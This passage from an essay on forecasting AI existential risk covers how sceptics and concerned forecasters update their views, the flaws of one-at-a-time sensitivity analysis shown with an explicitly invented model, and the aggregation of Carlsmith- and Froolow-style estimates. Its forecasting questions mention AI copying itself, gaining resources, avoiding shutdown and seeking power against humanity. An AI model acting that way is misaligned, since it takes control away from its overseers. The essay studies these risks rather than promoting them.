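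| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 24% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The US requires testing before AI is deployed | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Superforecasters think technology able to cause extinction is over 90% likely by 2100 | 40% / 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| Testers find AI able to copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1.00% / 0.10% |
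| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1.00% / 0.02% |

Each figure is a separate median, so a row does not describe any one person. Still, the two camps would change their forecasts in response to different events. A solution to alignment would remove nearly all of the concerned group's worry but would not change the median sceptic's forecast. More lethal technology would raise the sceptics' estimate about fourfold and leave the concerned group's unchanged. This fits their other beliefs. Many sceptics thought that killing everyone would be too difficult, while the concerned group mostly assumed that a sufficiently capable AI with the wrong goals could do it.

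The crux that most narrowed the gap between the camps was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown. By the study's measure, learning the answer would close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for a typical pair. Most of that narrowing comes from the case in which the testers don't find these abilities, because the concerned forecaster would then become slightly less worried. If the testers did find them, the pair would end up further apart, because the concerned forecaster's estimate would rise far more than the sceptic's.

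A small effect was to be expected. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think they have more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%. And if one event could settle most of a disagreement, and both sides agreed on how likely that event was, they would disagree less now.

For each camp, the most informative question due to be settled by 2030 was whether its own peers (superforecasters for the sceptics, alignment researchers for the concerned) would change their minds. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered said they would not change their forecasts at all if the alignment researchers became less worried. "They seem to think very differently to me," one explained, which is close to Dellsén's reasoning. The concerned group would take some notice if superforecasters changed their minds, but much less than if alignment researchers did.

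This could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants treated their peers' opinions as information. If people whose judgement you trust become worried by 2030, something alarming has probably happened, which is a good reason to update. Updating this way also means a whole camp could change its beliefs together when only a few members have examined the evidence.

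The study can't show how a person would react to several events at once, because nobody gave forecasts that assumed two or more of them together. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the questions are presumably not independent, since power-seeking AI is more likely in a world where AI also writes and deploys AI. It did not know how correlated the questions were, so it did not know how participants would update on a combination of answers.

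The conditional forecasts do not isolate causes either, because most participants seem to have considered everything each event would imply about the world. For example, strict AI laws in the United States might reduce the risk, but their passage might also mean that something frightening had prompted them. A participant could therefore give a higher risk estimate if the laws passed without thinking that the laws do harm.

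### Does one belief pull the others along?

If people's beliefs about AI always changed together, evidence of faster AI progress than expected would also change their views on alignment and governments. The table suggests that this depends on the kind of progress. Sudden gains in efficiency, the item closest to a fast takeoff, would triple the sceptics' estimate of the risk and raise the concerned group's by about 40%. AI solving new mathematical problems would hardly change either estimate.

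Expectations of progress and fear of extinction were more clearly separate in the earlier tournament. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and that neither side substantially changed the other's views. AI experts gave a median 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%. Yet the two groups often agreed about AI in the near future. For example, the experts' median date for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035.

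OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. A 2025 follow-up found that both groups had greatly underestimated AI progress, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary source. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that AI later achieved. Because both groups erred in the same direction, their mistakes about near-term progress do little to explain why they disagreed so much about extinction.

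Later forecasts have had the same problem. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. The following month, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described a change of position in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of its rapid progress in mathematics.

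These are changes in beliefs about speed. A proof shows what an AI can do, but it is much weaker evidence about whether an AI will follow its developers' intentions or whether a government could restrain the company that owns it. Progress in mathematics also doesn't lead everyone to the same timeline. In a debate that Patel hosted later that November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave only about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median estimate for full automation was 2040.

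Some direct evidence about views of governments goes against the usual combination of beliefs. The 2023 collaboration began just after OpenAI released GPT-4, which many people found startlingly capable. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their risk estimates during the project, and none raised theirs. Three of the six said this was because policymakers and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown or halt in AI research now seemed more likely. For these three, a leap in capability had improved their view of the political response. However, this is a small sample, and the project did not record whether they also came to expect a faster takeoff.

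The concerned group also expected governments to act. Its median chance of the United States requiring tests before deployment was 80%, compared with the sceptics' 10%, although on a separate question about AI regulation the sceptics gave the higher figure, 50% to 36%. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues list society's ability to respond adequately as a main point of disagreement, and the sceptics were more hopeful about it. The concerned group apparently expected many rules but doubted that they would be enough, so asking only whether governments would act would have put many of its members on the wrong side of this disagreement.

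The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed more about misalignment than about misuse. For extinction that an AI causes intentionally by 2100, the concerned group's median was 12% and the sceptics' was 0.02%, a 600-fold difference. For extinction through human misuse of AI, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%, about a 17-fold difference. The sceptics gave a higher probability than the concerned group (4% compared with 2%) to a large fall in human well-being because of misuse. Someone who moved from the sceptical camp to the concerned one would therefore greatly raise their estimates of some dangers and might lower others.

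### Why the pattern across people is not a rule for one person

The collaboration also asked about explosive economic growth, defined as world output growing by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. The lowest probability anyone in the concerned group gave was 15%, and the highest any sceptic gave was 11.2%. Among these 22 people, the group that thought catastrophe more likely also thought explosive growth more likely. The organisers had recruited people from opposite ends of the debate, which makes the pattern look stronger than it would in a random sample.

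Ten of the 22 said they would become more worried if they learned that explosive growth had arrived, eight would become less worried, and four would not change their estimate. Among the concerned, six of the 11 would worry less. One of them reasoned that such growth would mean people had found a way to control very powerful AI. The camps differ in whether they expect explosive growth, but that difference does not show how such growth would affect the risk.

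Two beliefs can be perfectly correlated across people even if nobody would revise one after learning about the other. Suppose everyone in one camp gives a 90% chance to fast takeoff and a 90% chance to hard alignment, everyone in the other camp gives 10% to each, and all of them consider the two questions unrelated. If takeoff turns out to be fast, nobody has a reason to change their mind about alignment, so the first camp stays at 90% and the second at 10%.

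Before takeoff, a funder who trusts both camps equally puts the chance of hard alignment at 50%, halfway between their estimates. Suppose the funder thinks one camp has the right probabilities for both questions but doesn't know which. A fast takeoff then raises the funder's confidence that it is the first camp from 50% to 90%, which raises the funder's estimate of hard alignment to 82%. The correlation between different people's beliefs has become a correlation within the funder's own beliefs, because the funder treats a camp's success on one question as evidence that it is right about the other.

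Whether that is reasonable depends on why the beliefs went together. A camp's success on speed is good evidence that it is right about alignment too if both answers came from a sound understanding of how AI develops, but much weaker evidence if its members borrowed their views on alignment from friends. A commenter in *ingroup deference*, a discussion on an effective altruism forum, argues for trusting a successful group more widely. The commenter thinks that effective altruists have long been more open than others to science-fiction possibilities, and that people should defer to them more as more of these come true.

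The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much we should trust either camp's forecasts for 2100 if its forecasts about AI in 2030 prove accurate. The answer probably differs between assumptions. Forecasters who expected AI's advances in mathematics years later than they happened have shown a poor sense of how quickly AI improves, which is a good reason to doubt their estimates of takeoff speed. It is a much weaker reason to doubt their views on governments, because many superforecasters have a long record of being right about them.

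## How does changing one assumption at a time mislead?

A funder who gives some credence to two opposed camps will have correlated uncertainties, even about separate questions such as alignment difficulty and takeoff speed. One-at-a-time analysis ignores this correlation. Each run sets one assumption to an unusual value and leaves the rest at their averages, so no run describes the future that either camp expects. The effect on a ranking of dangers is easiest to see in a model small enough to check by hand.

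### A ranking that passes nine tests

The model below is invented, and so is every number in it. It has four inputs:

- *a* is the chance that alignment fails.
- *f* is the chance that takeoff is too fast for anyone to correct the failure.
- *c* is the chance that states respond competently.
- *m* is the chance that someone makes a grave attempt at misuse.

A misalignment catastrophe happens if alignment fails, takeoff is fast and states don't respond competently, so its probability is *a* × *f* × (1 − *c*). A misuse catastrophe happens if someone attempts one and the state fails to stop it, so its probability is *m* × (1 − *c*). Power concentration requires a fast takeoff, which gives somebody a large lead, and a competent state, whose machinery is worth seizing. Even when both conditions hold, it happens only one time in ten, so its probability is 0.1 × *f* × *c*. Someone who thinks competent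 states mostly restrain their own leaders would use a different formula for power concentration.

The baseline values are 0.2 for both *a* and *f*, 0.5 for *c* and 0.12 for *m*. The funder tries 0.05 and 0.55 for each of *a* and *f*, 0.2 and 0.8 for *c*, and 0.06 and 0.24 for *m*. For simplicity, the funder ranks the dangers by probability alone, as if all three catastrophes were equally bad and equally easy to prevent.

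| Run | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2% | 6% | 1% |
| *a* = 0.05 | 0.5% | 6% | 1% |
| *a* = 0.55 | 5.5% | 6% | 1% |
| *f* = 0.05 | 0.5% | 6% | 0.25% |
| *f* = 0.55 | 5.5% | 6% | 2.75% |
| *c* = 0.2 | 3.2% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| *c* = 0.8 | 0.8% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| *m* = 0.06 | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| *m* = 0.24 | 2% | 12% | 1% |

Misuse comes first in all nine runs, but misalignment comes within half a percentage point of it in two. Most analysts would call the ranking robust, though a careful one might worry about those two close results.

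Now suppose the funder tries three worldview bundles instead. They use only values that the funder has already tested.

| Bundle | *a* | *f* | *c* | *m* | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard and fast | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 24.2% | 19.2% | 1.1% |
| Slow and manageable | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.05% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Fast with capable states | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.55% | 1.2% | 4.4% |

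Each danger ranks first once. Because the numbers are made up, the example proves only that a ranking can stay the same in every one-at-a-time test and still change between worldviews. It doesn't show how often this happens in serious models of AI risk. The nine runs failed to reveal the change for three reasons, each of which could also affect a serious model.

### Corners that no run visits

The simplest reason is that no run combined hard alignment with a fast takeoff. At baseline, misalignment risk is 2% and misuse risk is 6%. Raising either *a* or *f* alone to 0.55 adds 3.5 points to misalignment risk, leaving it half a point below misuse. If the model were purely additive, so that the two effects summed, making both changes would raise misalignment risk to 9%, three points above misuse.

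In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues accept one-at-a-time analysis when a model is linear. That is fair if the aim is to measure each input's effect, because in a linear model a given change in an input has the same effect whatever values the inputs start from, so the analyst can add the effects up. But someone who only checks whether the ranking stays the same in each run doesn't add up the effects, and can get the wrong answer even from a linear model.

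Saltelli and colleagues also use a geometric argument, which first appeared in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, to show how much the method leaves out. A model with three inputs can be pictured as a cube, where each point is one combination of values and the baseline is at the centre. Moving one input to its highest or lowest value leads to the middle of a face, never to a corner. All six of those points lie on a sphere that just fits inside the cube and fills about half of it. The sphere's share of the space shrinks quickly as inputs are added, falling to 0.25% with ten. One-at-a-time analysis explores even less than that, because its runs stay on a few straight lines through the centre.

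For the funder's four assumptions, the sphere fills about 31% of the space. Each of the 16 corners is twice as far from the baseline as the farthest of the nine runs. Misuse ranks first in 11 of the corners, misalignment in four and power concentration in one.

The geometric argument, though, measures the corners by volume, which can differ from their probability. If extreme values are rare and independent of each other, the corners will contain very little of the probability, and skipping them may do little harm. If the values are correlated, most corners become even less likely, but a few can become quite likely, and those are the corners where people with coherent worldviews are found.

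Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields to see how common the problem is. Researchers changed one input at a time in 34% of the papers and changed inputs together in 41%. The other 25% had no sensitivity analysis or did not make the method clear. Only 7% of the models were clearly linear. Saltelli and colleagues concluded that 42% of the papers failed to explore the space of inputs properly, but the figure depends on how unclear cases are treated. In the 2017 preprint, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues counted 57 papers that had definitely used one-at-a-time methods on a nonlinear model. That is 20% of the total, or 37% if the unclear papers are left out. The share rises to 65% if being unclear counts as a flaw.

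*Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (UABDivulga, 2016) gives a much higher figure of 96% for papers from 2014. That figure came from searching papers for the names of approved methods. The search misses papers that varied all the inputs together and just plotted the results, so the count by human reviewers is more reliable.

Researchers who model AI risk also vary one assumption at a time. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies racing through an 18-month takeoff with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan's appendix recalculates the main results for takeoffs of 9 to 36 months and varies the other parameters one at a time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) does the same with four choices behind its estimates of danger.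 *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) recalculates its main results with a 36-month takeoff, and all but one of its comparisons keep their direction.

These checks are useful. Gan's, for example, show that the model cannot reproduce its assumed racing speed if takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. But they also show how an assumption about governments can stay fixed without anyone pointing it out. In the AI Futures Project's example, outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the same regime cuts it to 10%, which removes the same proportion of the danger. This treats regulators as equally effective in both cases. That is a reasonable default, but people who are optimistic about the technology are often optimistic about governments too, and would expect a larger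 cut.

Leaving out combinations of extreme assumptions also makes the overall uncertainty look smaller than it is. The misalignment risk ranges from 0.5% to 5.5% in the funder's nine runs, but from 0.05% to 24.2% across the three bundles. Saltelli and colleagues suspect that some modellers avoid changing every assumption at once partly because the resulting range is embarrassingly wide. A modeller may not want to tell a client that a project could bring either large gains or large losses.

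### Effects that depend on each other

The invented model multiplies its inputs, so their effects don't simply add up. With *a* and *f* both at 0.55 and the rest at baseline, the misalignment risk is 15.1%, compared with the 9% given by adding the separate effects. The extra 6.1 points come from the interaction between *a* and *f*. Raising *a* from 0.2 to 0.55 adds 3.5 points when *f* is 0.2 but 9.6 points when *f* is 0.55, and a single bar on a tornado diagram can't show both increases. The second increase is larger because a failure of alignment matters more if nobody has time to correct it.

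Interaction can also make an input look important to a ranking when it isn't. State competence has a big effect on misalignment and misuse in the table of nine runs. But both formulas contain the same factor, (1 − *c*), which cancels out when the funder compares the two. Misalignment is the more likely catastrophe whenever *a* × *f* is greater than *m*, however well governments respond, so better estimates of state competence wouldn't help the funder choose between them. State competence doesn't cancel out when the funder compares either danger with power concentration, because that formula contains *c* instead of (1 − *c*).

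Two causes of racing interact strongly in Gan's model. Companies race partly because finishing earlier improves their odds of winning a commercial prize, and partly because each company bears only some of the risk that its speed creates. Gan asks how much of the danger from racing comes from the contest for the prize. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and a common speed rule. The average over both orders of removal is 44%, which implies that removing the contest second closes only about 19%. The order matters because a company that counts only a third of the risk gives every benefit of speed, including better odds of winning, three times as much weight relative to that risk. Companies that count all of the risk therefore have much less reason to speed up for the prize.

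Misuse can involve interactions too. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) breaks the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks into the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack. In its nine scenarios, all four factors contributed to the increase in risk from AI, and none stood out as the main cause. The paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions yet, but its structure helps show how changing one factor at a time can mislead. If harm is the product of the four factors and each rises by half, one-at-a-time analysis shows four separate increases of 50%. Adding those up suggests that harm would triple, but it would actually grow about fivefold. Better AI could easily raise several factors at once, so the runs in which only one rises may be the least realistic.

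### Correlations that the analysis leaves out

Even after checking the corners and allowing for interaction, the funder still doesn't know how likely each corner is. If the funder thinks the three bundles are equally likely, the average risks are 8.3% for misalignment, 7.2% for misuse and 2.0% for power concentration, so misalignment ranks first.

Suppose the funder keeps the same values and frequencies for each assumption but draws each one independently. Alignment is still hard one time in three, and takeoff is still fast two times in three. The averages become 3.3% for misalignment, 4.8% for misuse and 2.3% for power concentration, so misuse again ranks first. The formulas and values have not changed, so the whole difference comes from the correlations.

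The misalignment risk falls so far because it depends on several things going wrong together. In the bundles, hard alignment, fast takeoff and weak states coincide one time in three. With separate draws, the full "Hard and fast" combination occurs only twice in 81 draws (about 2.5%). Power concentration becomes slightly more likely with separate draws, because fast takeoff and capable states then occur together more often.

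Misalignment also leads under unequal weights, as long as "Hard and fast" gets more than about 15% and the other two bundles share the remaining probability equally. A funder with no idea what weights to use needs some other rule for choosing between the bundles.

In an additive model, correlation would not affect these averages, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages whether or not the parts are related. It would still affect how often the ranking changed. Ignoring correlation therefore distorts expected risks most when the assumptions also interact, as they do in any model where a catastrophe requires several failures at once.

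Statisticians have found the same problem in more general settings. *Local Polynomial Estimation for Sensitivity Analysis on Models With Correlated Inputs* (2008) warns that results can be highly misleading if an analyst treats correlated inputs as independent. *Global sensitivity analysis in probabilistic graphical models* (2021) compares a network of 15 inputs, some of them linked, with a copy that lacks the links. Some inputs that mattered through their links to others had a much smaller effect in the copy, so an analyst who used only the copy would have overlooked them. Both papers use variance-based measures, which divide the spread in a model's results among its inputs.

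However, correlation often makes no difference to the decision. In Naveršnik and Rojnik's *Handling Input Correlations in Pharmacoeconomic Models*, adding correlations between inputs usually left the best choice of treatment unchanged but significantly changed the estimated value of getting more information. Health economists often compare two treatments with similar structures, which may make their choices more stable than a ranking of three dangers that respond to governments in different ways. Still, a funder should not assume that adding correlations will overturn a ranking. The larger effect might be on which research seems worth paying for.

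### Changing an assumption and learning about it

Holding everything else fixed is sometimes right. Suppose a research programme would cut *a* to 0.05 without affecting takeoff speed, governments or would-be attackers. To estimate the programme's effect, the funder should change only *a*. Even if hard alignment and weak states usually occur together, that is no reason to expect that making alignment easier would strengthen states.

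But the other assumptions don't have to stay at their *baseline* values. The funder gets the right figure by holding them fixed within each bundle and then averaging the gains across bundles. At baseline, the programme cuts the misalignment risk from 2% to 0.5%, a gain of 1.5 points. In "Hard and fast" it cuts the risk from 24.2% to 2.2%. In the other two bundles *a* is already 0.05, so the programme achieves nothing. If the bundles are equally likely, the average gain is 7.3 points, nearly five times the baseline gain.

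Some actions change several assumptions. An agreement to slow AI development would reduce *f* and might raise *c* by giving governments more time. The funder should then change both, but raise *c* only by the amount the agreement would cause.

Suppose instead that strong evidence convinces the funder that *a* is 0.55. If the other assumptions stay at baseline, the misalignment risk is 5.5% and misuse still comes first. But among the three bundles, only "Hard and fast" has *a* at 0.55, so the funder should also expect a fast takeoff, weak states and frequent misuse. The misalignment risk is then 24.2%, and it overtakes misuse. The 5.5% figure would be right if something had made alignment harder and left the world otherwise average, but 24.2% is right if the funder has found out which kind of world this is.

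Glynn, Griffin and colleagues (2024), in *Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating*, draw a similar distinction in health economics between knowing an input's true value and knowing what a change in that input would do. One-way analysis shows how much an input can influence the result, separately from how uncertain anyone is about it. They recommend it for adapting a model to social groups whose inputs may differ, and a different method for deciding which inputs to research.

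Their example is a model comparing two cancer treatments. For each input, they estimated how many years of healthy life better decisions would add each year, across all patients in the United Kingdom, if doctors knew the input's true value. Learning the effect of treatment intensity was worth 0.36 years and learning the effect of a new technique was worth 0.19, but learning both was worth 2.41, over four times the sum. A third input, the baseline rate at which the cancer returned, had by far the largest influence in the one-way analysis. Learning it alone was worth nothing, but it added 1.06 years once the other two were known.

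This is probably because one treatment was so far ahead, with a 99.5% chance of being the better choice, that new information about a single input could rarely reverse the decision, while information about two could. The funder's ranking behaves the same way, since neither *a* nor *f* alone can put misalignment first. A funder who values each AI risk research question separately might therefore reject two projects that would be well worth funding together.

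### Letting the other assumptions follow

Health economists have a version of one-way analysis that is suited to learning. McCabe, Paulden and colleagues (2020), in *One-Way Sensitivity Analysis for Probabilistic Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, argue that the ordinary kind gives decision-makers biased and incomplete information. Their alternative still examines one input at a time, but the others are free to vary. A funder could use it as follows:

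1. Choose one assumption, such as takeoff speed, and pick a set of values that covers its whole probability distribution. Ten or a hundred evenly spaced percentiles would do.
2. Hold takeoff speed at the first value and run the model many times, drawing all the other assumptions at random each time.
3. Average the results for each danger, which gives its expected risk *conditional* on that takeoff speed.
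4. Repeat this for every other value of takeoff speed, and plot one curve for each danger. The ranking changes wherever the two highest curves cross.

The random draws in the second step have to depend on the value the funder has fixed. If takeoff is fast, the draws for state competence should reflect how competent the funder expects governments to be in a fast takeoff. A funder who draws from the usual distribution accounts for uncertainty and interaction but again leaves out the correlations.

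Because the values are percentiles, the curves also show how likely a change in the ranking is. *Probabilistic One-Way Sensitivity Analysis with Multiple Comparators* (McCabe, Tramonti and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to three or more options and applies it to tests that help breast cancer patients avoid unnecessary chemotherapy. One of the tests, Oncotype DX, could cost anywhere from $270 to $7,593. It was the best option until its cost neared the 60th percentile, so there is about a 40% chance that the cost is high enough for another strategy to be better. Giving everyone chemotherapy was better value than Oncotype DX only if the test's cost was above the 97th percentile. An ordinary tornado diagram shows that the best choice could change, but not how likely that is.

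With only three equally likely bundles, the funder can do the calculation by hand. Fixing an assumption at one value rules out some bundles, and the funder averages the rest.

| What the funder learns | Bundles that remain | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.55, *c* = 0.2 or *m* = 0.24 | Hard and fast | 24.2% | 19.2% | 1.1% |
| *a* = 0.05, *c* = 0.8 or *m* = 0.06 | Slow and manageable; Fast with capable states | 0.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
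| *f* = 0.55 | Hard and fast; Fast with capable states | 12.4% | 10.2% | 2.75% |
| *f* = 0.05 | Slow and manageable | 0.05% | 1.2% | 0.4% |

Misuse came first in all nine of the original runs. Here it comes first only if the funder learns that takeoff will be slow.

In the table, learning that misuse attempts are *more* likely puts misalignment first, which looks absurd. This happens because a high *m* appears only in "Hard and fast", so it is a sign of everything else in that bundle. The result follows from the three bundles as a statement about what the funder should believe, but treating it as advice about what to do would be a bad mistake, because preventing misuse attempts would not make AI systems any better aligned. The table also can't separate the effects of *a*, *c* and *m*, which always change together in these bundles. A larger and less tidy set of bundles would separate them,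 and would probably make the results less dramatic.

McCabe and colleagues conclude that analysts no longer need to report ordinary one-way analyses. That goes too far for a funder, who needs to know what a grant would change as well as what a piece of evidence would imply. Glynn and colleagues' position is more useful here because they choose the method to suit the question.

Computing time is a fairly small obstacle. *A Computationally Efficient Alternative Method for Probabilistic One-Way Sensitivity Analysis* calculates that a typical health model with 100 inputs, ten values for each and 1,000 random draws per value needs a million runs. The funder's four assumptions would need 40,000, which an ordinary laptop can do in moments if the model is a few lines of arithmetic. Choosing the distributions for the random draws is much harder, because somebody has to estimate how competent governments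 would probably be if takeoff were fast, and how that would differ if it were slow.

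## Can a model keep its assumptions correlated?

A model can link its assumptions, but its builder has to specify the links. The best-known attempt to quantify the danger from misaligned AI has no explicit links. It splits the danger into six steps, estimates the probability of each and multiplies the probabilities together. This works for one person with a consistent set of estimates, but it can give badly wrong results when an analyst combines several people's estimates or is torn between two worldviews.

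### Six steps, multiplied

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each step has a probability that assumes all the earlier steps have happened:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its situation (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build it (80%).
3. Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
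4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage, on the order of $1 trillion (65%).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%, which Carlsmith later raised to about 10%. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, so multiplying them is valid even if the steps are closely related. In 2023 Sammy Martin, Lonnie Chrisman and Aryeh Englander turned the argument into an interactive model that lets users enter their own numbers. If one person enters the numbers for every step, the result reflects that person's whole worldview.

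Suppose a funder thinks two worldviews are equally likely. Each of three steps has a probability of 0.9 in the worried worldview and 0.1 in the relaxed one. The risk is then 72.9% if the worried view is right and 0.1% if the relaxed one is, so the funder's overall estimate is 36.5%.

If the funder's software instead picks 0.9 or 0.1 separately for each step, the average risk falls to 12.5% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). Six of the eight equally likely combinations mix the two worldviews and describe a future that neither side expects, with a risk of only 8.1% or 0.9%.

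The funder could also get 36.5% by multiplying, but only with the right conditional probabilities. The first step has a 50% chance. If it happens, the second has an 82% chance, for the same reason as in the earlier example of two camps, and if both happen, the third has an 89% chance. A person who answers "50%" to all three questions has forgotten that each question assumes the earlier steps have happened, which is an easy mistake to make in a survey.

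### Mixing 42 people's answers

In 2022 a health economist who writes as Froolow entered an essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropy that wanted its views on AI challenged. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* argued that people were overestimating the danger because they ignored how uncertain each step was. Froolow surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Froolow based the questions on Carlsmith's steps, but assumed that AGI would be invented and separated an AI that escapes control from one that somebody deliberately orders to cause a catastrophe.

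Multiplying the average answers to the six questions gave an 18.7% chance that out-of-control AI would cause a catastrophe. When Froolow asked for the overall probability directly, the average was 23.2%.

Froolow then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 to explain why we see no aliens. In each of 5,000 simulations, a spreadsheet picked one answer at random for each of the six questions and multiplied the answers. One simulation might combine a pessimist's view of alignment with an optimist's view of whether people could contain a rogue system.

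Just over half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, while about 5% gave a risk of at least 50%. Low results are common because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and adding a sixth answer of 100% doesn't change the result.

Froolow's headline figure of 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, calculated by converting each probability to odds (20% becomes 0.25), averaging the logarithms and converting the result back to a probability. The simple mean of the same 5,000 results was about 9.6%.

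One reader suggested a way to check whether the mixing mattered. If people's answers to different questions were unrelated, multiplying each respondent's own six answers should give much the same distribution as multiplying answers from different people. Froolow did the calculation:

| | Answers mixed across people | Each person's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |
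| Simple mean | 9.6% | 17.3% |

Keeping each respondent's answers together raises the simple mean by a factor of 1.8 and the geometric mean by a factor of 1.4, though the comparison is slightly rough because some respondents left questions blank. Switching from the geometric to the simple mean multiplies the result by 6 or more. With both changes, the risk is 17.3%, close to the 18.7% that the essay was written to correct.

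The geometric mean is also a poor way to detect correlation. In the funder's example with two worldviews, keeping each worldview's assumptions together nearly triples the simple mean, from 12.5% to 36.5%, but raises the geometric mean of odds only from 3.2% to 4.9%. The geometric mean of the probabilities would be 2.7% either way, because it depends only on the average logarithm of each step's probability, which is the same whether or not the steps are correlated.

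Froolow anticipated this problem, calling the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters" in the essay. In Froolow's example, if the first AGI is a simulated human brain, that might affect both when it arrives and how easy it is to align, so a program shouldn't sample the two independently. Froolow tried to model such correlations but concluded that the job needed a better statistician.

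In reply to critics, Froolow published the correlations between the 42 people's answers. There were more correlations than chance would produce, but most involved the question about alignment. Froolow had also merged two pairs of steps, treating the steps in each pair as inseparable, and low-risk results remained common. This is a fair defence of the essay's main claim, that multiplying uncertain steps produces many low results and a few very high ones, but it doesn't support the 1.6% figure.

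A few respondents strongly influenced that figure. Ten of the 42 gave at least one answer below 10%, and one of them gave four. After another reader asked about extreme answers, Froolow reran the model without the lowest tenth, and the geometric mean rose to about 7%.

### Which average should a funder use?

The choice of average matters so much here that it needs to be settled before correlation. Suppose a funder thinks the chance of some event is either 1% or 49%, with even odds between the two. The simple mean is 25%, and the geometric mean of odds is about 9%. Someone offers the funder a bet that pays $80 if the event happens and costs $20 if it doesn't. The funder should accept, because over many such bets it would gain an average of $5 per bet, but a funder who used the 9% figure would refuse.

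The simple mean is therefore the right summary of a person's own uncertainty. If we read Froolow's results as the chances of living in different worlds, they are inconsistent with the headline figure of 1.6%. A 5% chance of a world with at least a 50% risk adds at least 2.5 percentage points to the total by itself.

The geometric mean of odds is easier to justify when an analyst pools several people's forecasts of the same thing, and Froolow's data came from a survey. One critic proposed pooling people's answers to each question with the geometric mean, working through the remaining uncertainty, and then taking a simple mean to decide what to do. That seems sensible, but the pooling step discards the correlations between each person's answers, so the analyst would have to restore them.

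Froolow thought the argument about averages missed the point, because a single number doesn't show the difference between a safe world and a dangerous one. In one of Froolow's analogies, a house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then explains that the chance is 50% if a certain bad electrician did the wiring and about 1% otherwise. The owner should find out who did the wiring, because the house needs rewiring at once if it was the bad electrician and almost nothing if it wasn't.

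This is good advice if the spread of results reflects real differences between possible worlds, but a survey can't guarantee that it does. One respondent might answer 50% because they think the outcome is a toss-up, and another because they think alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible and don't know which. The survey records the same answer for both, although only the second respondent's uncertainty resembles the uncertainty about the wiring. Froolow's simulations show how much people disagree, and a funder has to decide separately how much of that disagreement to adopt as its own uncertainty.

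Mixing different people's answers removes all the links between the answers. This is an improvement if the links come from shared habits of thought, but a loss if they come from how AI actually develops.

### Drawing values that go together

A funder who wants to keep some of the links, but not all, can use a copula. A copula describes how the percentiles of several assumptions go together and leaves each assumption's own distribution alone. Perrier (2025) proposes copulas, along with repeated random simulation, for modelling how AI affects risk across a whole workflow. The most common version works as follows:

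1. Choose a distribution for each assumption, as in any simulation.
2. Draw one number per assumption from bell curves that have the desired correlation.
3. Turn each number into a percentile, so that an unusually high draw might become the 95th.
4. Use the value at that percentile of the assumption's own distribution, then run the model.

Analysts often state the link they want between two assumptions as a rank correlation, which compares the order of the draws and ignores their size. It equals 1 if the highest draw of one assumption comes with the highest draw of the other, the second highest with the second highest, and so on. Rank correlation suits assumptions with very different units, such as takeoff speed in months and state competence on a scale from 0 to 1.

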